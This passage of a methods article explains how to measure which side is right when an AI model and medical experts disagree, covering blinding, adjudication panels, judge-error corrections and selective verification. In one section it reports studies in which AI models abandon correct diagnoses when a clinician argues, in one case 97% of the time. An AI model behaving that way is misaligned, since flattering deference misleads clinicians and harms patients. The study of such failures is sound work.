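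These rates are too uncertain to use as *d* in the formulas. The human rates come from 300 X-rays and the AI rates from 604 others. The human readers could also open the original radiology report after about two minutes. Sharma and colleagues report near-perfect agreement on pneumothorax (a kappa of 0.92) across 22,712 X-rays with several readers. With yes-or-no answers, a kappa that high means two readers differ on at most 4% of images, so the 37.6% in the table must come from different images or a different way of counting.

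Physicians also disagree when they assess written answers. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations that OpenAI built to test AI models, and part of it records whether physicians thought a model's response met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Differences in how strict or lenient physicians were overall accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. A study would therefore gain more from asking several physicians about each case than from searching for one reliable physician.

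In 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, only two physicians gave a judgment, so a split has no majority. Researchers could count the cases in which an AI contradicts two physicians who agree, but they would need at least three physicians per case to study majorities. They should also report how many cases they dropped because the experts split, since a *q* for unanimous panels does not apply to those cases.

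Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%. Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but researchers can fix it. If a case leaves out the patient's age, the AI and the expert may disagree only because they assumed different ages.

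In *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025), seven physicians diagnosed patients from 360 chat transcripts. The paper reports that a model's score could change several-fold depending on which physician served as the reference. Researchers who use single experts as the reference should therefore choose them in advance and report *q* for each.

Using a published guideline as the expert view avoids having to choose an individual expert, but guidelines change. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to medical recommendations and gave models both the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes but fully incorporated only 77.9%. A study should therefore specify which edition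 of the guideline was in force when each case arose, or it may count an outdated answer as correct.

Reviewers can also disagree about how to apply a guideline. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which three urologists used the same guidelines to review 124 consultations. The urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

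### When two answers contradict each other

For graded answers, the simplest rule is to count a contradiction only when the difference would change what someone does. *Performance of Double Reading Mammography in an Iranian Population* (Moradi, Ganji and colleagues, 2013) compared two radiologists who used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for mammograms. It treated categories 0, 4 and 5 as positive and 1, 2 and 3 as negative, and counted a difference as significant only if one radiologist's rating was positive and the other's was negative. Under this rule, a 3 contradicts a 4 but not a 1.

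Free-text answers need a rule for deciding when two phrases mean the same thing. Kopanichuk and colleagues accept two diagnoses as a match if, for example, they are synonyms or one is a more specific version of the other. Rotavirus gastroenteritis matches a general diagnosis of infectious gastroenteritis, but acute pancreatitis does not match a flare-up of chronic pancreatitis. People should check such labels, because in one of the paper's examples pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs, is labeled a match for interstitial cystitis, a bladder condition.

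They then trained a program to apply the criteria. It was 98% accurate on 1,469 test pairs but missed 10% of the true matches. In a study of 1,000 cases with 900 real agreements, a program with the same miss rate would wrongly count about 90 of them as disagreements, almost as many as the 100 real ones. Someone should therefore read every apparent disagreement before counting it.

An answer can be incomplete without contradicting the experts. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the responses in the study by Zeng and colleagues and found that 144 did not fully incorporate the revised guidance, but only 61 of those were clinically incorrect.

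Hedged answers are common enough to affect the result. In CheXthought, about 61% of readings contained expressions such as "likely" or "cannot exclude", as did 84% of readings of poor-quality images. If one researcher reads "cannot exclude pneumonia" as a yes and another reads it as a no, they will count different cases as disagreements. It is better to ask the AI and the experts for a definite answer and, separately, for the probability that it is right.

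Refusals and missing answers should have their own category. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) compared verdicts from experts and an AI on 153 items from a test of writing database queries. The AI had never examined 40 of the items, and agreement was 71.2% if those counted as a "no" from the AI and 63.7% if they were left out. Researchers should also report how often each side gave no answer, because an AI that declines the hardest questions will have a different *q* from one that attempts them all.

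### Why both answers must be given blind

Some disagreements may disappear before anyone can count them if the expert sees the AI's answer first, as with the Moscow brain scans. Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer and its sources. Their counts imply 219 initial disagreements in which one side was right, and the AI was right in 171 of them (78%). The physicians then adopted the AI's correct answer in 110 of those cases and abandoned their own correct answer in 17 of the other 48. That left 92 disagreements, and the AI was right in 61 of them (66%).

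*q* fell because the physicians switched to the AI's answer more often when it was right. Some may have changed their minds just from taking a second look, which the study can't rule out because it had no group that reconsidered without the AI. But how the AI's answer is presented seems to matter too. When physicians thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support.

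Researchers need experts' unaided answers to tell which matches with the AI came from following it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists matched a wrong AI answer 93 times. Their diagnosis without the AI had also been wrong in 81 of those cases, and they had changed from a correct diagnosis in only 12.

Expert readings in routine records may not be independent. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1.1 million women in England, where two people read each mammogram. When the first reader recalled a woman for more tests, the second reader was more likely to recall her too if they could see the first decision. Reporting systems in the United Kingdom let second readers see the first reader's decision, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Researchers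 who want independent readings from such records should check what each reader could see.

AI models can follow experts as well. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of AI models on 61 published hospital cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When the models worked alone, their lists of diagnoses had at least three in common with the clinician's in 65.8% of runs. This rose to 93.5% after they saw the clinician's list, although they were instructed to do their own analysis. Seeing a list that lacked the correct diagnosis made the models less likely to include it, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 for GPT-4o.

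In a further test, a simulated clinician argued with the model. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis every time the clinician argued for it, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. After an argument with a model like this, almost no disagreements would remain, regardless of who had been right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched to the correct diagnosis only about 27% of the time and gave up a correct one about 6% of the time. Newer models may behave differently.

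The AI should therefore answer first or in a separate session, without the expert's conclusion anywhere in its input. This requires some care, because case files often contain someone's opinion. Sharma and colleagues note that the stated reason for an X-ray often names or strongly implies the diagnosis. Both sides can have that information if they would have it in practice, but the AI should not see notes that the participating expert wrote after examining the case. (Anyone who later judges the disagreements should be blind too.)

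A study can also measure who is right in the disagreements that remain after experts have considered the AI's answer. This requires a second set of expert answers, collected after the blind ones and reported separately.

### What to record for each case

The direction of a disagreement can matter more than anything else about it. In the screening example above, the AI is right in about 1.5% of the disagreements in which only it reports cancer, and in about 98% of those in which only the doctor does. The overall figure of 23% describes neither situation. For each case, including those where the two sides agree, researchers should record:

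- both original answers, so that the direction is clear
- how confident each side was before it saw the other's answer
- every expert's individual answer, because a 3–2 majority and a 5–0 majority are different evidence
- the exact model version, the date and any settings that affect its answers
- the full prompt, including documents or tools that the model could use
- refusals, unusable answers and the reason for any exclusion

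A model can also give different answers to the same question. Researchers should decide in advance whether to count its first answer or the most common of several. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and checked whether models repeated a clinician's harmful suggestions. The models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, but only 5.3% in more than half of the runs. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends repeating runs with fixed settings and starting a new session for each case so that earlier cases cannot influence later answers.

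### Why a changed model needs a new measurement

A small improvement in an AI can change *q* a lot. Suppose an AI and an expert are both 95% accurate, so *q* is 50%. If an update raises the AI's accuracy to 97% and the errors are independent, *q* rises to 63%. An update that fixes some errors and introduces others can also change *q* for particular kinds of case without changing overall accuracy.

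Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of AI systems that write medical notes, in which a second model checked suspected errors. Changing only that model's instruction raised the share it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They advise treating a vendor's update to the underlying model as a new version even if the product keeps its name.

*Testing the Black Box* (2026) warns that companies can change the model, its hidden instructions or the way questions are routed in consumer health products without notifying users. When *CARE-MH* (2026) repeated earlier tests of mental health chatbots, some results differed, probably because the current versions of the models behaved differently from the originals.

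To test a new model, researchers can reuse the cases and the experts' blind answers and run only the model, provided that the cases are not in its training data. They can also reuse the verdicts on cases they have already checked, but the new model will contradict experts on some cases where the old one agreed with them, and someone will have to check those.

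## Having further experts judge the disagreements

Once researchers have collected a set of disagreements, someone has to decide which side was right in each. This step, called adjudication, adds new errors. A judge who picks the wrong side counts a correct AI answer as a mistake, or a mistaken one as correct. Disputed cases are often difficult, so judges may get more of them wrong than their general accuracy would suggest.

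### Choosing a reference standard

The usual options, roughly from strongest to weakest, are these:

| Reference standard | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or physical test | Whether a theorem is true or a tissue sample contains cancer | Whether that was the right statement or sample to test |
| Later outcome | What eventually happened | Whether anyone could have known it at the time |
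| Blinded panel | What several specialists conclude from the evidence | Mistakes that the whole field makes |
| One further expert | Slips that a second look reveals | Which of two defensible opinions is right |
| Another AI | Clear conflicts with a rule or a source text | Mistakes that AI models share |

Judging an AI by later outcomes can credit it for being right by luck. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes 93 women with cancer whom an AI had flagged and human arbitrators had cleared. In 80 of them, the cancer was found only between screenings or at the next round. Judged by outcome, the AI was right all 93 times. But in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer had a recorded location, the AI had not marked the right place, so it was wrong about what the image showed even though these women had or would soon have cancer.

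Some cancers found later were not visible on earlier images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women whose cancers appeared between screenings, and judged the images of 19 women (41%) to be normal even in hindsight. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that the share of such cancers that reviewers call "missed" depends heavily on whether they already know about the cancer. Before checking outcomes, researchers should therefore decide whether they are asking if the woman has cancer or if the image shows it. Treatment can also hide who was right. If doctors act on an AI's warning of a stroke and the patient stays well, nobody learns whether the warning was correct.

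Judging disagreements with another imperfect test is less conclusive than it seems. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compared a new laboratory test for respiratory infections with an existing one and ran a third test on the 86 results where they differed. The third test agreed with the new one in 55 (64%). The paper does not conclude that the new test was right in 64% of these cases, because the third test is a similar product with its own weaknesses. Asking the original AI or the original expert again is even less informative. According to the FDA guidance, repeating either of the two disputed tests provides no useful information about performance.

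### How to run a panel

When no proof, test or outcome can settle a disagreement, a panel of further experts is usually the best remaining choice. Its members should have had no part in the original answers. Each should first answer the case alone, without seeing either disputed answer, and then judge the two answers side by side, in random order. Researchers should keep both verdicts, because the first is not influenced by the disputed answers and the second lets judges consider arguments they had missed, which can matter a good deal for a proof or a rare diagnosis.

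#### Hiding which answer came from the AI

Labelling a text as human or AI changes how judges rate it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judged which of two texts better matched a literary style. They chose the AI's text significantly less often when correct labels showed who wrote each text, and 13 AI models acting as judges showed the same bias more strongly. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated comments labelled as human higher than those labelled as AI, even though many participants knew AI systems well.

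Hiding which answer came from the AI may not be enough to prevent bias, because judges still guess the source. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from expert advice, yet about 94% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. Some may have decided which advice they liked better first, then assumed it was the expert's. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared ChatGPT with physicians on questions about medication, all three evaluators could reliably identify the AI's answers despite the blinding.

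There is some evidence that knowing an answer came from AI does not change how experts rate it. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* compared 75 blinded and 75 unblinded ratings of AI answers to medical dilemmas and found the same median satisfaction, 4 out of 5. But the unblinded physicians had obtained the answers from the AI themselves, and rating satisfaction is different from choosing between an AI's answer and a colleague's. Since hiding the source takes little work, it makes sense to do it anyway. Someone outside the panel can rewrite both answers as short statements in the same format, and the judges can guess the source of each answer afterwards. If they guess well, the researchers should report that the blinding failed.

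#### Mixing in cases where the two sides agreed

A judge who knows that every case is a disagreement also knows that somebody probably made a mistake, and expectations like this affect how experts read cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared readings of the same 758 examinations in two settings. In routine screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists flagged 34% of these examinations. In a reader study where half the women had cancer, radiologists flagged 59%, and the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 96% to 67%. The study readers also knew that no patient would be called back because of their readings, so expectation may not explain the whole difference.

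Checking agreement cases can also reveal errors that both sides made. In a worked example in the FDA guidance, a new test and an older one disagree on 9 of 220 patients, and a reference standard shows that the new test is right in 8 of the 9. Both tests are wrong in 7 of the 211 cases where they agree. A researcher who checks only the disputes and then corrects the older test's results to match the reference standard will see agreement rise from 95.9% to 99.5%. The higher figure means very little, because such corrections can only turn disagreements into agreements. Even replacing the reference standard with a coin flip would raise agreement. The 8 in 9 is a legitimate value of *q* for the nine disputed cases, but researchers shouldn't use the corrected table to report overall accuracy.

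Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend choosing the agreement cases at random and keeping the reviewers blind to the verdict under review. The reviewers should also judge some disputes whose answers are already known from a stronger standard, to measure how often the reviewers are wrong.

#### Settling split votes

The researchers should write down the rule for split votes before the judges see any cases. The simplest rule is a majority vote among three or five judges. Discussion can help when one judge has noticed something the others overlooked, but it can also let a confident judge sway the others, so every judge should record a vote before any discussion. The report should give those individual votes and show whether *q* changes when it is calculated from only the unanimous verdicts.

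A majority vote is more accurate than the individual judges only if each judge is right more than half the time. If three independent judges are each right in 80% of disputes, their majority is right in about 90%, but if each is right in 47%, the majority is right in about 46%. Judges can be right less than half the time on exactly the disputes where the AI is wrong, as the data from Berger and colleagues below show.

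### When neither side is simply right

Some disputes have no winner, and judges who must choose one anyway will produce noise. Härtel (2026), in *Agentic Repository Mining*, gives a useful classification. He had several AI systems sort items from software projects, such as code changes and reviewers' comments, and compared the results with labels that people had assigned in earlier studies. At least two of the main AI setups contradicted the human label on 254 of 648 items. He inspected 100 of these and gave each one of four diagnoses:

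| What the AI had to decide | Label should change | Label stands | Ambiguous question | Cannot be resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a changed line helps fix a bug | 7 | 6 | 18 | 3 |
| Whether a comment discusses a security defect | 20 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Whether a project is serious software | 4 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| What a code change was for | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 17 | 40 | 6 |

In the largest group, 40 of the 100, the question is ambiguous and more than one label is defensible. For example, the instructions did not specify whether a test that checks a bug fix counts as part of the fix or as a test. A panel cannot settle that by studying the code more closely, so someone has to rewrite the question.

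The human label was wrong in 37 (69%) of the 54 disputes that had an answer. The AI's *q* could be lower, since the AI's label may also have been wrong in some of those 37. The sample covers some tasks more thoroughly than others, and weighting each task by its number of disputes lowers the 69% to about 64% and raises the share of ambiguous disputes from 40% to 42%.

The differences between tasks are more informative than the total. For the security comments, the label had to change in 20 cases and stood in one. The AI systems had seen the surrounding discussion and the people who assigned those labels had not, so the AI's advantage there came largely from having more information. In one dispute about code changes, a change was labeled a fix because the programmer had described it as one, but the code only rewrote the same check more tidily and added some logging. For the question of what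 counts as serious software, most of the disputed labels stood.

Härtel made the diagnoses alone, and 28 of the 100 concerned labels from his own earlier study, so another judge might divide the cases differently. The four categories are still worth copying. For questions with more than two possible answers, judges also need a verdict of "both wrong". Researchers should leave ambiguous questions out of *q*, because nobody can be right about them, and report how many there were. A question judged "cannot be resolved", by contrast, may well have a right answer that the available evidence does not reveal.

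Abou Mrad and colleagues make a similar distinction for medical notes. If two clinicians disagree about whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care, one of them has made an error, because this is a matter of fact. But whether a note is complete enough is partly a matter of judgment, and forcing a verdict would hide that clinicians differ.

### How often an extra person picks the right side

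*Beyond AI advice* has the best available data on this. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. The ten datasets described earlier contain 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Most have a reference standard that does not depend on a panel's opinion, such as laboratory examination of skin lesions and colon growths, or a record of whether offenders were rearrested within three years.

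The researchers reused answers that people had already given without AI help instead of recruiting new judges. For each case, they tried every possible pair of people, with one as the original judge and the other as the tiebreaker. The tiebreakers therefore did not know the other two answers or that there was a dispute.

People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The tiebreakers then divided as follows:

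| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Second person backs the AI | 71% | 53% |
| Second person rejects the AI | 29% | 47% |

When the AI was wrong, the second person independently made the same mistake slightly more often than not, a tendency Berger and colleagues note. Many of these cases presumably had a tempting wrong answer that the first person had avoided and the second did not.

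In 1,000 cases there would be about 340 disputes, with the AI right in 210. The second person would back the AI in 149 of those 210 and reject it in 61 of the other 130. That makes 210 correct verdicts, or 62% of the disputes, the same as always siding with the AI. The procedure still gave more accurate final answers than showing people the AI's advice did, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points depending on the dataset, because people who saw correct advice often ignored it. But a single ordinary reader's verdict is weak evidence of who was right in a given dispute. A verdict for the AI raises the chance that it was right from 62% to 68%, and a verdict against it lowers the chance to 50%.

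A panel chosen for skill should do better than these ordinary second readers. Many were members of the public, and laypeople made all the rearrest predictions, which account for 1,983 of the 3,220 cases. In five of the datasets, the researchers sorted people into thirds by accuracy. When the first person came from the weakest third, the final answers were 17 points more accurate with a tiebreaker from the strongest third than with AI advice, but 1 point less accurate with a tiebreaker from the weakest third. Most of the AI systems were also old or simple, including ChatGPT 3.5 and a basic word-counting program, so the rates may not apply to disagreements with current models.

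### Correcting for the judges' mistakes

If we know how often judges err, we can correct for it. Write *s* for the share of verdicts in favor of the AI, *u* for the share of disputes in which judges back the AI when it is right, and *v* for the share in which they reject it when it is wrong. Verdicts for the AI come from both kinds of dispute:

*s* = *uq* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *q*), and therefore *q* = (*s* + *v* − 1)/(*u* + *v* − 1).

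With the tiebreakers' rates, *u* is 0.71 and *v* is 0.47, so

*q* = (*s* − 0.53)/0.18.

In the 1,000 cases above, the second person backs the AI in 218 of 340 disputes, so *s* is 64%, and the formula returns the true *q* of 62%. (Rounding matters here. An *s* of 64.1% gives 62%, while exactly 64% gives 61%.)

The two figures are close only by coincidence. With judges like these, *s* would be 53% if the AI were wrong in every dispute and 71% if it were right in every one. A result of 53% would therefore mean that the AI was always wrong, not that the two sides were about equally good.

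The correction also magnifies errors, because *s* moves through only those 18 points as *q* goes from 0 to 100%. A 5-point error in *s* becomes an error of about 28 points in *q*. If the judges were right in 90% of both kinds of dispute, the formula would be *q* = (*s* − 0.1)/0.8, and the same error in *s* would become an error of about 6 points in *q*. An *s* of 64% from those judges would mean a *q* of 67.5%.

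Epidemiologists have long used this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI models that grade other models' answers, and they include the uncertainty in the judges' own error rates. Suppose judges decide *n* disputes, and researchers estimate *u* from *m*₁ known disputes in which the AI was right and *v* from *m*₀ in which it was wrong. Leaving out some small adjustments, the 95% margin of error for *q* is

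1.96 × √[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *q*²*u*(1 − *u*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *q*)²*v*(1 − *v*)/*m*₀] / (*u* + *v* − 1).

With 300 disputes and 100 known cases of each kind, the margin is about 9 points for the 90% judges. It is about 48 points for judges like the tiebreakers, which makes the estimate nearly useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns about small values of *u* + *v* − 1. The value was much higher in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an AI judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge's two rates were 87.1% and 96.8%, and the correction did not change the study's main conclusions.

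Lee and colleagues' method assumes that judges err at the same rates on cases with known answers as on the rest. The method allows the AI to be right more often in one set than in the other, but the known cases should be real disputes of similar difficulty. A judge's accuracy on all cases can't replace error rates measured on disputes. The figures from Berger and colleagues imply that people were right in about 69% of all cases, yet only 47% of tiebreakers rejected the AI when it was wrong.

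Researchers also should not reuse the 0.18 in another study; they need to measure *u* and *v* for their own judges. The tiebreakers' rates are estimates from a statistical model fitted to ten very different datasets, and they are not perfectly consistent with each other. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, and the first person was right in 57% of those (13% of all cases). A second person drawn from the same group should do at least as well on the cases that the first got right, so simple counts would probably put *v* above 47%. If *v* were 57%, the divisor would be 0.28, and an *s* of 64% would mean a *q* of 75% instead of 61%.

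### Judges who share one side's mistakes

Judges from the expert's own profession bias the result against the AI, as an answer key written by colleagues does, because they reject the AI's answer when it corrects a mistake they all make. In the breast screening study, a researcher who had used the arbitrators' decisions as the reference standard would have counted all 93 of the AI's correct warnings as false alarms. Those 93 cases were selected because the arbitrators overruled the AI and cancer followed, so they show the direction of the error but not how often arbitrators are wrong.

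An AI judge can bias the result the other way. Suppose the AI is right in 60% of disputes, and judges always side with a party whose mistake they share but are otherwise right 90% of the time.

| Judge | *u* | *v* | Verdicts for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares neither side's mistakes | 90% | 90% | 58% |
| Shares a third of the expert's mistakes | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Shares a third of the AI's mistakes | 90% | 60% | 70% |

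Every row covers the same disputes, but the AI wins or loses most of them depending on the judge. Adding judges who share those mistakes does not help, just as it does not with panels of experts.

Choosing an AI judge from a different company does not fully solve the problem, because models from different companies also share errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a system that gives advice on children's care, in which AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and a panel of several models agreed with the physicians no more than the best single model did. When asked for a pass or fail, the judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In another study they cite, AI judges detected added or altered facts in medical notes but did little better than chance at detecting missing ones. An AI judge with that weakness would tend to favor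 whichever side had left something out.

AI judges cost little to run, but measuring their errors takes human verdicts that could have been used to judge the disputes directly. Lee and colleagues compare these two uses of a fixed number of human verdicts, which they treat as correct. When *q* is near 50%, their result implies that even an unlimited supply of AI verdicts is worth having only if the AI judge is right in at least about 85% of both kinds of dispute. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers. None met their condition for being worth using, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, a much weaker model met it.

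The correction formula can remove a tilt only if it shows up in the known cases. If other members of the same profession supplied the "known" answers, a mistake that the whole profession makes will look like good judgment, and *u* will come out too high. The known answers should therefore come from a proof, a physical test or an outcome wherever possible. Recruiting judges who trained in a different specialty or country also helps. So does giving judges evidence that neither side had, such as a later scan that shows a tumor, because it may lead even a judge with the same training as the experts to side against them.

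## When the true answer is known for only some disagreements

A panel can judge every disagreement researchers give it, but many researchers instead use records that contain the true answer only if someone made a particular decision. A biopsy result exists only if a doctor ordered the biopsy, and a defendant can miss a court date only if a judge released them. This is called selective verification, where researchers learn the true answer for only some cases and those cases were not chosen at random.

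One side's answer often determines which disagreements get checked. If a doctor suspects a tumor and the AI does not, the doctor orders a test, and the result shows which was right. If only the AI suspects a tumor and nobody acts on its answer, the patient goes home without a test. The records then contain many test results for the doctor's suspicions and few for the AI's.

When the AI and the expert disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them says yes. A study that tested everyone for whom either said yes would therefore settle every disagreement. Calculating *q* would not require testing anyone whom both had cleared. In practice, few programs test every yes.

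### Eye disease that only the AI reported

In the Canary Islands, family doctors check eye photographs of people with diabetes for damage to the retina, called diabetic retinopathy. If the photographs look normal, the patient comes back in a year or two. If the doctor sees disease or is unsure, an ophthalmologist also looks at them. In *A New Deep Learning Algorithm with Activation Mapping for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Pareja-Ríos, Ceruso and colleagues (2022) ran an AI on photographs from 221,806 past visits, so its answers could not have influenced anyone's decision.

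The AI reported retinopathy in 11,824 patients whose photographs a family doctor had labeled healthy. No ophthalmologist looked at those photographs at the time. But 6,578 of the patients came back for another screening, and 2,798 of them eventually reached an ophthalmologist, who diagnosed disease in 1,258.

Ophthalmologists therefore found disease in 45% of the patients they saw. Nobody knows about the other 9,026. If none of them had disease, the share among all 11,824 patients is 11%. If all of them did, it is 87%. In general, if researchers check *k* of *N* disagreements and find the AI right in *r* of them, then

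*r*/*N* ≤ *q* ≤ (*r* + *N* − *k*)/*N*.

The distance between the two limits equals the share of disagreements left unchecked, here 76 percentage points. Collecting more disagreements does not reduce it unless researchers also check a larger share of them.

The 2,798 patients an ophthalmologist checked were probably more likely to have disease than the 9,026 who went unchecked, because patients reached an ophthalmologist only if they came back and a family doctor then saw disease or had doubts. If we assume only that the unchecked patients were no more likely to have disease than the checked ones, the range becomes 11% to 45%. We could narrow it further by counting the 3,780 patients who came back but never reached an ophthalmologist as healthy, but that would mean trusting the family doctors in the kind of dispute we are trying to settle.

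Some of the disease may have begun after the disputed visits, as can happen with cancers found between screenings. To test this, the researchers had another ophthalmologist re-read photographs from those visits in a blinded comparison.

| Photographs re-read | Retinopathy | Other eye disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222, from the 1,258 patients with a later diagnosis | 68% | 21% | 11% |
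| 262, from all 11,824 disputed patients | 36% | 34% | 30% |

According to the paper's abstract, the AI detected signs of retinopathy early in all 1,258 patients. The first re-reading supports this for about 860 of them (about 68%).

The second re-reading is more useful for measuring *q* because it drew patients at random from the whole group. It suggests that the AI was right about retinopathy in 36% of these disagreements, with a margin of error of about 6 points. This range, from 262 re-readings, is much narrower than the one from years of follow-up in the records. Another 34% of the patients had some other eye disease. The AI was wrong to report retinopathy in them, but the family doctor was also wrong to label them healthy. If the question is whether the patient had any eye disease, the AI was right in about 70% of the disagreements.

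The 36% still depends on how readily the re-reader reports retinopathy. Pareja-Ríos and colleagues also had an ophthalmologist re-read 266 visits in which the AI had reported retinopathy and the program's ophthalmologists had found none. The re-reader saw retinopathy in 33% of them, almost the same rate as in the disputes with family doctors. Either the AI was right against ophthalmologists nearly as often as against family doctors, or the re-reader reported retinopathy more readily than the original readers did. If the second explanation is right, 36% is too high.

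When a family doctor reported retinopathy, by contrast, an ophthalmologist looked at every case. The AI called 22,834 of those visits healthy, and the published counts imply that the ophthalmologists agreed with the AI in at least 78% of them. Using only the disagreements that ophthalmologists settled at the time would therefore give a *q* of at least 78%, but it would leave out every case in which only the AI saw disease. If the 36% holds for all 15,107 of those cases, *q* for both kinds of disagreement together is between 60% and 75%.

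### Mammograms that only one reader flagged

Unlike in the Canary Islands, people acted on the AI's answers in the ScreenTrustCAD trial at a Stockholm hospital, but an AI warning did not lead directly to a test. Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram independently (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists who could see the AI's findings discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. Only recalled women had further imaging, and only those who still had suspicious findings had a biopsy.

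A later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, covers 54,991 women and separates the results by who had flagged the mammogram. These are the groups in which the three readers were divided:

| Who flagged it | Mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per recall | Cancers per flagged mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
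| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |

In the first two rows, the AI's warnings look more than six times as good as a single radiologist's when judged by cancers per recall, but only about a third as good when judged by the share that led to a recall. Both comparisons depend on which warnings the radiologists chose to pursue in their discussions. They pursued only 86 of the AI's 1,886 warnings, presumably the most convincing ones, and such strict selection tends to produce more cancers per recall.

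Dividing the cancers by all the flagged mammograms gives about 1.0% for the AI and 0.5% for the single radiologist. This is a fairer comparison, but the selection still affects it, because nobody looked further for cancer in the flagged women who were not recalled, 1,800 with an AI warning and 1,595 with a radiologist's warning. Both percentages are therefore minimums. They would be equal if 10 of the 1,595 women had cancer and none of the 1,800 did. That would be about 1 in 160 of the women with a radiologist's warning, not far above the trial's overall cancer detection rate of about 1 in 200.

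A German study illustrates how much the recall decision matters. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added a different AI program to the usual two readers for 15,356 women. Subtracting their results for two readers from those for all three shows that only the AI flagged 861 mammograms, which led to 149 recalls and 10 cancer diagnoses. The German radiologists recalled 17% of these women, and 7% of those recalled had cancer, compared with 4.6% and 22% in Stockholm. Comparing only the recalled women would make the Stockholm AI look three times as reliable, but the number of cancers per flagged mammogram was almost the same, at 1.2% in Germany and 1.0% in Stockholm. The programs and populations differed, so the match may be partly luck.

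Lehnen and colleagues counted a case as negative if the radiologists recommended no further tests. This convention is common, but when used to calculate *q*, it counts 712 cases whose true answers are unknown as AI errors.

The Stockholm radiologists dismissed many of the AI's warnings. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious inclined the radiologists toward a negative decision. In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers also say that these mammograms may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. We can't tell from either explanation how many of the dismissed women had cancer. The AI had marked the right place in all 19 cancers that only it had flagged, so at least those warnings were not right by chance.

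The trial team planned to follow the women for 23 months and count the cancers dismissed in the discussions. The analysis of recalls came out before that count was available, and the count appears not to have been published since.

### Defendants who stayed in jail

Machine learning researchers call the same difficulty the selective labels problem, and much of their work on it concerns bail. Suppose a program predicts whether a defendant will return to court if released. When the program and the judge disagree, the outcome shows which was right only if the judge releases the defendant. If the judge detains someone the program expected to return, nobody can observe whether he would have done so. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that the court record can even mislead, because a detained defendant appears in court as a result of the detention.

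Even when a judge releases a defendant, what the defendant does next is not a perfect measure of the true answer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that bail gives a released defendant a financial incentive to return, so what he does may depend partly on the terms the judge set. Bail is the best-known setting where the true answer is known for only some cases, but *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies with the same problem in laboratory testing, child welfare, hiring, lending and policing.

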